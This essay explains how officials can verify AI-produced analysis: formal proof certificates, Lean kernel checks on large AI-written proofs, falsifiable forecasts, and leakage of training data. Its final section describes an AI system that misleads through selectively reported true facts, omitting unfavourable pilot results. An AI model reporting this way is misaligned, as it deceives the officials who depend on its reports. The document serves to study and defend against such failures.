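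Nobody could check every AI-written paper this closely. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich launched Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) to automate policy evaluation from start to finish, because most policies are never rigorously evaluated. Claude Code finds public data, analyses them and writes the paper. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes an analysis of 651 such papers, all produced without human guidance.

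In the Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, AI models audit the code, and no model evaluates its own work, according to a summary of the project. *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that an AI judge also compares each paper with published research without knowing which is which. The code audits can catch definite mistakes, though different models may overlook the same ones. The comparison is less useful to a ministry because the judge chooses the better paper but has no independent way of knowing whether its result is true, so a paper with the wrong definition of postal voting could win.

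Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may judge harshly an approach that differs from their own. But these judges had spent months on the same questions, and a ministry that commissions a new analysis will seldom have anyone who has done that.

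## Checking formal proofs and certificates

Unlike a clean rerun, a valid proof or certificate can settle a question that has an exact answer. A clerk can check some certificates by hand, but some proofs are so long that only a computer can check them.

### A plan with a certificate

In this invented example, a ministry has four road crews and six units of money. A corridor of speed cameras takes one crew and one unit and prevents three deaths. Rebuilding a junction takes one crew and three units and prevents five deaths. An AI system proposes three corridors and one junction, which would prevent 14 deaths, and claims that no other plan would prevent more.

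An official can see at once that the plan uses four crews and six units. To check that it is the best plan, she might expect to have to try all the others. Instead, the system tells her to count the crew limit twice and the money limit once. If x is the number of corridors and y the number of junctions, the limits are

x + y ≤ 4 (crews)

x + 3y ≤ 6 (money)

Doubling the first and adding the second gives

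3x + 5y ≤ 14

The left side is the number of deaths a plan prevents, so no affordable plan can prevent more than 14, and the proposed plan prevents exactly 14. The official doesn't need to know how the system found the plan or the multipliers, because the proof would hold even if they were guesses.

Such multipliers exist for every linear program that has a best solution. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums, and allows fractions. When projects have to be whole, the multipliers may not prove that the best plan is the best. With seven units of money, the same multipliers show that no plan can prevent more than 15 deaths, but the best plan with whole projects still prevents only 14. The official would know that this plan was within one death of the best, but she would need a longer certificate to rule out 15.

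The certificate proves that the plan is optimal for the model, but it is no evidence that the figures of three and five deaths are right. If the other figures are right, the plan is still the best as long as a junction prevents between three and nine deaths. If it prevents only two, four corridors would be better. To find out how many deaths a junction prevents, the official would have to check the studies behind the estimates.

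McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying algorithms*, argue that software should routinely produce evidence like this. A certifying algorithm gives a certificate with each answer, and a simpler program checks it. Suppose a host asks whether she can seat her guests at two tables with no two enemies together. The certificate for a yes is a seating plan, and the certificate for a no is a ring containing an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to sit at alternate tables, which is impossible with an odd number. Both answers are easy to check, unlike in the book tour problem, where a no may lack a short proof. A valid certificate shows only that one answer is correct, and the same program may get the next one wrong.

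### Proof assistants and their kernels

Most theorems need much longer evidence than two multipliers. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees reviewed the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then organised a project to check the proof by computer, and completed it in 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the project took about 20 work-years.

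Projects like this use a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. It has a large outer layer that translates the author's shortcuts into elementary steps, and a small kernel that checks each step against fixed logical rules. For example, the kernel would accept B if the proof had already established A and "if A then B", but not if the only support for B were that it held in every case anyone had tried. A mistake in the outer layer is usually harmless, because the kernel rejects faulty steps. The user therefore has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but not whoever wrote the proof.

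Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Because AI systems can now write Lean code, researchers have produced formal proofs far faster than Hales's project did.

Kernels can have bugs too. De Moura, who created Lean, says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding them. He had published two reports on kernel flaws in August of that year. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory itself is consistent. A fault in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still make it accept one, so Lean's developers translated it into another programming language as a second kernel, con-ron.

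In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean marking a bogus short proof as checked, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. A tick on the screen is therefore weaker evidence than a separate kernel's acceptance of the exported proof.

### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to read such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He tells readers to ask four questions, especially when an AI system wrote the code.

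A formal statement may not match the informal one it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it even though the intended theorem remains unproved.

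Some formal statements also depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. To understand the formal statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would usually have made the theorem false.

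Sometimes the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code, and Buzzard counts about 38 results where this happened. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that the code proves the result in the title.

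The checker has to confirm that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process the whole library without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to endorse the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also suggests isolating AI-written code from other files, since the code could in theory delete them.

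Code that appears to prove a statement may not do so. A library might redefine a familiar term so that its final theorem looks right but is trivial. It might also contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or assume an extra axiom. A program called Comparator guards against these problems by comparing the theorem with a separate copy of the intended statement and listing the axioms used.

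To find out whether the proof relies on a kernel bug, the checker exports the proof and runs several independent kernels on it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Buzzard recommends Comparator for this check too, in a "paranoid" mode.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers found around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and no comments.

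The statement was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already contained it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before. In words, Mathlib's version is

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, which mathematicians have long known to be zeros of the zeta function. The statement also excludes 1, where the function has no finite value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

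Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began publishing results on the day of the announcement. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the time and outcome of each check and includes the files needed to repeat them. The table combines his results with Maier's account of the situation on the morning of 22 November.

| Buzzard's question | What had passed | What was still running |
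|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Specialists had vetted Mathlib's definition, and volunteers reread it | Nothing |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files compiled without errors | Nothing |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms | The kernel stages of the official Comparator run |
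| Does it rely on a kernel bug? | Lean's own kernel accepted every file separately, and nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron accepted the proof | Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels on the full exported proof |

On 21 November, before the last runs had finished, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and reported that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file. The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked this file, although Maier reports that that kernel's run was still unfinished the next morning. The statement may refer to the earlier check of each file separately. Xataka later reported that every kernel had accepted the proof, but gave no details of the slow runs.

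Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, and a newer con-leche accepted it. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps, then passed when Sutherland raised the limit. In neither case had a kernel found a false step. Sutherland also compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the flaw that Trail of Bits reported, so the agreement of separate kernels was especially important.

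Some of these kernels are more independent of the proof's origin than others. According to de Moura, Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under a Lean developer's supervision. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code. However, Lean's official kernel verified the consistency proof, and nanoda and lean4lean come from other developers. Anyone who distrusts Sutherland's setup can download the exported proof and run a kernel themselves. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. It took Sutherland less than four minutes on 64 processor threads, while Alpöge's timeline for the discovery covers almost six weeks.

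The verification programs could all work properly and still certify the wrong statement, so people had to read Mathlib's definitions to rule that out. The newsletter Understanding AI wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs, but this is true only of the proof's steps.

The checks also left the argument unexplained. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he presented it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Maier concludes that nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. That matters to mathematicians, and a similar gap in other fields would matter to a public body that has to give reasons for its decisions.

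The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a competing proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. AI critics may therefore help with written proofs as well as with computer programs.

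### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Alpöge's release had no written proof that could differ from the Lean code. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, started from a short, familiar statement that mathematicians had accepted as a theorem since the 1990s. Dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days on the formalization. Anthropic lists 29,511 theorems in the finished proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passed two external checkers. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself. He said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The project did show that AI systems could formalize a very large body of existing mathematics.

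OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result, announced four days later, is harder to interpret. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI published a written proof that a solution can blow up, or stop being smooth after a finite time. It also published Lean code that it said formalized the paper's results. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

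In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five more, so it proves a weaker result. The paper and the code also give different bounds on a term involving pressure and reach them by different arguments. The formal bound contains an extra quantity and can't simply be substituted for the paper's bound.

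A small example by Bastounis and colleagues shows how a correct formal proof can accompany a faulty written one. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to translate a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned Lean code with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code compiled and was a valid proof of the theorem, but the written proof still contained the error.

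Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's written proof needs ordinary peer review, because the Lean code supports only the theorems it states. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose and translate it faithfully, a problem they rank as harder than the halting problem. That limit applies to methods that must work on every possible text, so a specialist can still compare one lemma with its translation. GPT-6 Astra itself identified the difference between four and five derivatives in less than three and a half minutes, and the researchers could then confirm it in the two documents.

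The checks someone needs depend on which part of the result they want to use. If they need only the final theorem, they should check its formal statement and the kernel results. An engineer who wants to borrow an estimate from page 95 needs to know that the estimate itself has a formal proof, since a proof of the final theorem might not use it.

A summary of a theorem can also be broader than the theorem itself. Hales describes OpenAI's result as forced blowup, meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result without that force, but Torres reports that Terence Tao considered their written proof incomplete. A newspaper could summarise both results as "Navier-Stokes solved", even though proving one would not prove the other.

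### Tax rules, allocations and software

Many questions that a government faces contain a precise part, though few are as precise as the Riemann Hypothesis. Tax and benefit rules are an example. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for legislation. Programmers write the code beside the text of the law, so that a lawyer can compare them passage by passage. When the team wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation.

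Once a rule is precise, an AI system can help prove that the rule has a desired property or find a case where it doesn't. For example, if a benefit paid 200 euros a month to anyone who earns no more than 1,500 euros, someone whose pay rose from 1,500 to 1,501 euros would lose 199 euros overall. A clerk can confirm this case in seconds without knowing how the system found it.

Suppose the ministry instead reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every euro earned above 1,500, until nothing is left. A short proof now shows that the cut in this benefit is never larger than the pay rise that caused it. Testing a thousand sample households could not establish that for every income. But the proof covers only this benefit, while the ministry cares about the household's whole income, and some people may still lose money when they earn more. If income tax takes another 30 cents of each extra euro and a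 housing benefit falls by 40 cents, the person loses 1.20 euros for each extra euro earned.

Formalizing a law forces programmers to settle questions that its drafters left open. For a rule about people who "live alone", a programmer must decide whether a student who comes home every weekend counts. If the programmer guesses, every later proof will rely on an answer that a court may reject. A lawyer therefore has to check the definitions, even if a computer checks everything that follows from them.

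Allocation problems are often easier, because people can agree on the rules before they see who benefits. For example, a city that uses a system to assign children to schools may require that no child would prefer another school that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. With 10,000 children and 50 schools, a program has to examine at most 500,000 child-school pairs. If it finds a violation, the family can verify it from the published priorities. The check confirms that the assignment follows the rules, but parents can still reasonably argue that the city should not give priority to children who live nearby.

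Proof assistants are well suited to software because a program is already a formal object. An agency could ask for a proof that a payment system never pays the same invoice twice, or that no user can open another person's tax file. Such a proof covers every input its assumptions allow. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved important parts correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. They came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified code. An agency that buys verified software should therefore read the list of assumptions and test those first.

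### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between the statement a computer checked and the claim people care about. In pure mathematics, specialists can close this gap by reading the definitions, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis. For claims about roads, diseases or economies, someone also has to show that the definitions and assumptions describe the real world, which no proof assistant can do.

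In the invented speed-limit case, an AI system could formally prove that each death prevented costs less than 7 million euros if the exponent is at least 2.7 and the other figures are right. The proof would rule out arithmetic mistakes and list the assumptions together, so that an opponent could challenge them. But the exponent would be as uncertain as before, so telling a minister that the AI had "proved" the limit worthwhile would be badly misleading.

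Some AI researchers hope to use proofs to control what AI systems do in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a system that controls traffic lights, the world model could describe the junction and its signals, the specification could forbid simultaneous green lights for crossing streams of traffic, and the verifier could prove that the system never shows them.

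That would be a valuable guarantee, since a wiring or programming error at a junction can kill people. But it would not prove that cars never collide there, because drivers sometimes go through red lights. A specification that forbids collisions would need a world model that includes drivers, brakes and ice.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) considers it a fundamental obstacle that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. He doubts that anyone can model something as complicated as a human body or a society accurately enough to guarantee that an AI system will not harm it. Even a very good model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and somebody would have to keep inspecting the physical equipment to confirm that it still matched the description in the proof.

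Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that a world model only needs to give a range of possibilities or an upper bound on the probability of harm, not an exact prediction. The operator can switch the system off when measurements fall outside the range. This reply is most convincing for equipment that engineers understand well and can monitor closely. In less familiar settings, the range may be too narrow to include what actually happens, or so wide that the guarantee is too weak to use.

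The same trade-off arises with the speed limit. With the other assumptions fixed, a proof that allowed for any exponent between 2 and 4 would not show which limit to choose. A proof that assumed an exponent between 3 and 4 would support the lower limit, but only evidence from real roads could justify the narrower range.

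## Asking for predictions that could fail

A ministry can get evidence from real roads by asking the AI system to predict what will happen on them and comparing the prediction with what happens. A good general forecasting record can't replace that comparison, because a system that is usually right about elections may still be wrong about speed limits.

### Turning advice into a test

A discriminating prediction names an outcome that rival explanations do not predict. In the invented case, even if the system correctly predicted that urban road deaths would fall next year, that would be weak evidence for the lower limit, because deaths would also fall if cars were becoming safer or a recession kept people at home. The official should first list such rival explanations, then look for outcomes that would differ depending on which explanation is right. Safer cars would reduce deaths on every kind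 of road, while a lower urban limit should leave motorway deaths roughly unchanged. The limit is also supposed to work by slowing traffic, so mean urban speed should drop to 42.5 km/h, which roadside measurements could show within weeks.

She then fixes the measure and the date. "Casualties will fall substantially in the coming years" can hardly fail, because its supporters can always wait another year or choose another kind of casualty. A usable version would be "The official register will show 480 urban road deaths for the next calendar year, counting anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash." The prediction also needs a range that excludes the 600 deaths expected if the limit does nothing, so a range of 400 to 620 would be useless.

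Nobody should be able to alter the prediction afterwards. The official can give dated copies to the national auditor and to an opponent of the policy. If the prediction must stay secret at first, she can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that anyone can recompute once the ministry releases it. Changing even one character in the file would change the code.

### What one year of deaths can show

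Road deaths vary from year to year even when nothing about the roads changes. If the deaths are roughly independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and about 95% of yearly counts fall within

expected deaths ± 1.96 × √(expected deaths)

This gives a range of about 437 to 523 for the 480 deaths the system predicts, and about 552 to 648 for 600 deaths. The ranges don't overlap, so one year of national data can distinguish between the two.

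To score the result, the official can calculate how much more probable it is under one prediction than under the other. For a count of k deaths, the ratio is

(480/600)ᵏ × e¹²⁰

If 500 people die, the ratio is about 4,600 to one in favour of the system's prediction. At 538 deaths the two predictions do about equally well.

A region with 30 deaths a year is far too small for this test. The system would predict 24 deaths there, but the actual count typically varies by about 5 from year to year by chance, whether the expected number is 30 or 24. A count of exactly 24 would be only about twice as probable with the effect as without it. The table compares several versions of the test.

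| Test in the invented case | Expected if the system is right | Expected under the rival | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, one year, against no effect | 480 (437–523) | 600 (552–648) | No |
| Region, one year, against no effect | 24 (14–34) | 30 (19–41) | Yes |
| Region, twelve years, against no effect | 288 (255–321) | 360 (323–397) | No |
| Whole country, one year, against an exponent of 2 | 480 (437–523) | 535 (490–580) | Yes |
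| Whole country, three years, against an exponent of 2 | 1,440 (1,366–1,514) | 1,605 (1,526–1,684) | No |

The fourth row matters most to the ministry because the recommendation depends on the exponent. A year with 500 deaths would practically rule out the possibility that the limit has no effect, but the exponent could still be 2, which would reverse the recommendation.

### Other causes, and introducing the limit by lot

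These ranges allow only for chance, but deaths can also change for other reasons. A mild winter brings out more motorcyclists. If a recession cut traffic by a tenth and deaths fell in proportion, there would be 60 fewer deaths, half of the predicted effect. The statistics office might also change its rules for recording a road death. And if the ministry acted because the year with 600 deaths was unusually bad, deaths would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Using the average of the past five years as the baseline helps only with that last problem.

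A stronger test is to introduce the limit in some towns before others, choosing the order at random. Suppose there are two groups of towns, each group normally has 300 deaths a year, and only the first group changes its limit this year. The system predicts 240 deaths in the first group and 300 in the second. Weather, recessions and recording rules affect both groups about equally, so they can't explain much of a difference between them. If towns volunteered to go first, the test would be much weaker, because those towns may also be building safer crossings.

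This comparison is less sensitive than the national count. If the limit had no effect, the difference between the groups would stay within 48 deaths in 95% of years. If the true effect is the predicted 60 deaths, one year of data has only about a 70% chance of showing a gap outside that range. Two years of data would raise the chance of detecting the effect to about 94%, or less if deaths also vary between towns for other reasons. But if the system is right, each year of waiting means about 60 more deaths in the second group, which is a serious objection to delay if the ministry could introduce the limit everywhere at once. If it can't replace all the signs in one year, some towns have to wait anyway, and choosing them by lot adds no delay. With several waves of towns, deaths should fall in each wave when its limit changes, a pattern that a recession is unlikely to produce.

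### Predicting experiments that people have already run

The ministry may not have to wait if the relevant data already exist and the system hasn't seen them. For example, another country might have finished a trial of lower limits but not yet published the results. An official there could give the system the trial's design, record its prediction and compare it with the results the same afternoon.

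Researchers have used social-science experiments to find out how well AI does at this. In a 2026 *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, GPT-4 predicted how people would respond in 70 US survey experiments. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that it was often good at ranking treatments but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation between its predictions and the results was 0.81, according to Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*

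Shao and his colleagues checked how many of GPT-4's matches with human results a forecaster could also have achieved by always predicting "no effect". They counted a match when the data showed that a prediction was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result, conventionally a small difference. GPT-4 matched on 58 of 156 comparisons, and the "no effect" forecaster would have matched on 42 of those 58. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments, since a system that ignored them would have averaged only about 1.6 such matches. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a good reason to check whether a prediction of "no effect" would have succeeded wherever a system's prediction did.

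In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) made that comparison with newer systems. Vivalt gave the systems the registered plans of economics studies whose results first appeared in 2026 and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The studies covered subjects from school phone bans to savings in Kenya. The latest system, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

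| Method of prediction | Mean squared error, in squared standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always no effect | 0.040 |

The square roots of the first and last figures are about 0.15 and 0.20, so Astra's typical error was still about three-quarters as large as the typical effect. Some of that error came from chance variation in the studies. The systems' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six systems Vivalt tested, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

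A ministry might get less accurate predictions from the same systems. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the plans but used only 1,459 in the main analysis. The rest were often dropped because the papers reported no matching result. Vivalt also chose well-documented studies, and studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to predict.

Effects on behaviour may be particularly hard to predict. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small AI models answer as each of 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models' errors on individual answers were only 7% larger than those of two ordinary regression methods, but their errors on the treatments' effects were about twice as large. These errors were largest for effects on what people did rather than what they believed. The correlation between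 belief and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among one model's simulated participants. These models are well behind current ones, but the ministry needs to know how people will drive, and a system that infers this from what they say about road safety could make the same mistake.

Li and Ji's result also limits what we can conclude from realistic simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on past experiments and brought its answers 26% closer to the spread of human answers in studies left out of its training. Its estimates of treatment effects may not have improved by as much.

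### Keeping the answers away from the system

A prediction about existing data is worthless if the system has already seen the answer. Vivalt therefore used only papers released after each system's training cutoff, the date its training data end, and the systems had no web access. Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures in seminar abstracts, slides and news reports, and excluded a whole paper if any of its results had come out early. The systems were also asked to report whether they recalled a result. They flagged none in the remaining papers, although they did recognise some that Vivalt had excluded. Every system still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the best-predicted ones, so a few leaked papers are unlikely to explain the result.

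Telling a system to ignore what happened after a certain date is no substitute, because AI systems can't reliably tell when they learned something, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out. Restricting a web search to old pages is no substitute either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was old enough, but it was relevant to the query only because of what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, so returning it hinted at that event.

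Auditors often look for leakage by comparing a system's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) made a similar comparison on five leading systems, using only questions whose answers emerged after the cutoff. Four systems still did significantly better on the older questions, which would wrongly suggest leakage. They could not have memorised the answers, but their training data was more up to date for those questions. The comparison can also miss real leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the system with one whose training ended before any of the answers emerged.

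Small leaks matter more than one might expect. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from an honest estimate to the true outcome, Zhang and Stadie calculate that it removes this share of the squared error:

w × (2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it happens. The squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If a vague memory of the outcome had raised the forecast to 80%, the error would have been 0.04. Moving the forecast halfway to certainty removes three-quarters of the error.

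Unpublished results can leak too. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had studied the system for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for coding and drafting. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, so an official who withholds results for a test should never put them into any AI system, even to format a table.

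A system may also be able to work out an unpublished answer from earlier papers. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* describes how José Penadés and his colleagues gave Google's system a question about bacteria that they had already investigated in unpublished experiments. The system found their answer, but its input included a 2023 paper of theirs containing much of what it needed. Working out an answer this way is still useful, but it is weaker evidence that the system could answer a question without such a clue.

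### Predictions that test less than they seem to

The prediction of 480 deaths applies only if the ministry lowers the limit. If it keeps the old one, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. A ministry that follows encouraging forecasts and ignores discouraging ones will therefore catch only the errors that were too optimistic. Trying the lower limit in a few towns chosen at random would test both kinds of forecast. The prediction also needs to define what counts as lowering the limit, such as putting up new signs on 95% of urban streets by 1 March. Otherwise the system's defenders can explain away a failed prediction by saying the ministry never properly introduced the limit.

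Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. If police chiefs treat 480 as a target, they may send out more patrols and make it come true. A forecast of many deaths on one road may prompt officials to install speed cameras that prevent those deaths, making the forecast look wrong. A ministry's official figure can influence its own police force today, though Forethought may be right to expect that self-affecting forecasts in general will become a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters very highly. The ministry can avoid this by keeping the number sealed until the year is over, as long as it can lawfully do so.

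Sealing predictions does not prevent selective reporting. A developer could publish hashes for 40 predictions about different policies, then reveal only the few that came true by luck. A numbered public list of every prediction would prevent this, serving the same purpose as an analysis plan fixed in advance. Predictions about the distant future can still go unscored for decades.

A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, even though it wrongly put the Earth at the centre. In the invented case, measuring speed as well as deaths would expose some predictions that were right for the wrong reason.

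| | About 480 deaths | About 600 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed falls to 42.5 km/h | The result fits the system's explanation | The exponent is too high, or something else raised deaths |
| Mean speed stays at 45 km/h | Something else probably reduced deaths | Drivers ignored the limit, so the exponent remains untested |

If deaths fall to 480 while speeds stay the same, the ministry might not care why. But if the drop was caused by an ambulance service that started the same year, lowering the speed limit in another country would make trips longer without saving lives.

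## Detecting a misleading answer made of true statements

Suppose the report in the invented speed-limit case also describes a pilot, and says that road deaths fell in Norvik and two other towns after they lowered their limits. An official confirms this for all three towns in the casualty register. She reruns the analysis and gets the same figures. However, ten towns took part in the pilot, and deaths did not fall in the other seven. All her checks started from something in the report, so they could not reveal what it left out.

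This is selective disclosure, or reporting only the true facts that favour one conclusion. A system that has learned to give satisfying answers may leave out awkward results without intending to deceive, and the ministry would make the same mistake whether or not the omission was deliberate.

### How true statements mislead

An answer can mislead through what it omits, the order in which it presents events, what its statements imply, or the baseline it uses. The examples in the table are invented.

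| Source of the false impression | True statement | What readers wrongly conclude | What the checker should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Deaths fell in three pilot towns | The pilot succeeded | How many towns took part? |
| Order or juxtaposition | Norvik lowered its limit. Deaths there are down by a quarter | The lower limit saved lives | When did the fall begin, and what else changed? |
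| Implication | No pilot town has reported slower ambulances | Ambulances are as fast as before | Did any town measure this? |
| Flattering baseline | Deaths in one town fell by 20%, from 15 to 12 | The limit prevented three deaths | What was the average over the previous five years? |

If the town in the last row averaged 12 deaths a year before one bad year with 15, the 20% fall was only a return to normal.

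*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. A seller who lies by omission leaves a buyer's mistaken belief uncorrected, while a seller who palters says something true that encourages it. In 1998, a journalist asked Bill Clinton whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and he answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so a fact-checker who tested only his exact words would have found them true.

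### What three successful towns are worth

The damage from an omission can be calculated. Suppose that deaths fall in a pilot town with probability 0.8 if the lower limit works and 0.5 if it does not, independently of the other towns. If the official had picked the three towns at random, their results would favour the policy by

(0.8 / 0.5)³ ≈ 4.1 to 1

Now suppose that the author picked the three best results out of ten, would have done so whatever happened elsewhere, and does not mention the other seven. The official then learns only that deaths fell in at least three of the ten towns. The chance of that is about 99.99% if the limit works and 94.5% if it does not, so the evidence favours the policy by only

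0.9999 / 0.945 ≈ 1.06 to 1

If she then finds out that deaths fell in none of the other seven, the ratio becomes

(0.8³ × 0.2⁷) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0067

These odds are about 149 to 1 against the policy, so her view of the same three true statements should depend almost entirely on how the author chose them.

### When sceptical readers can force disclosure

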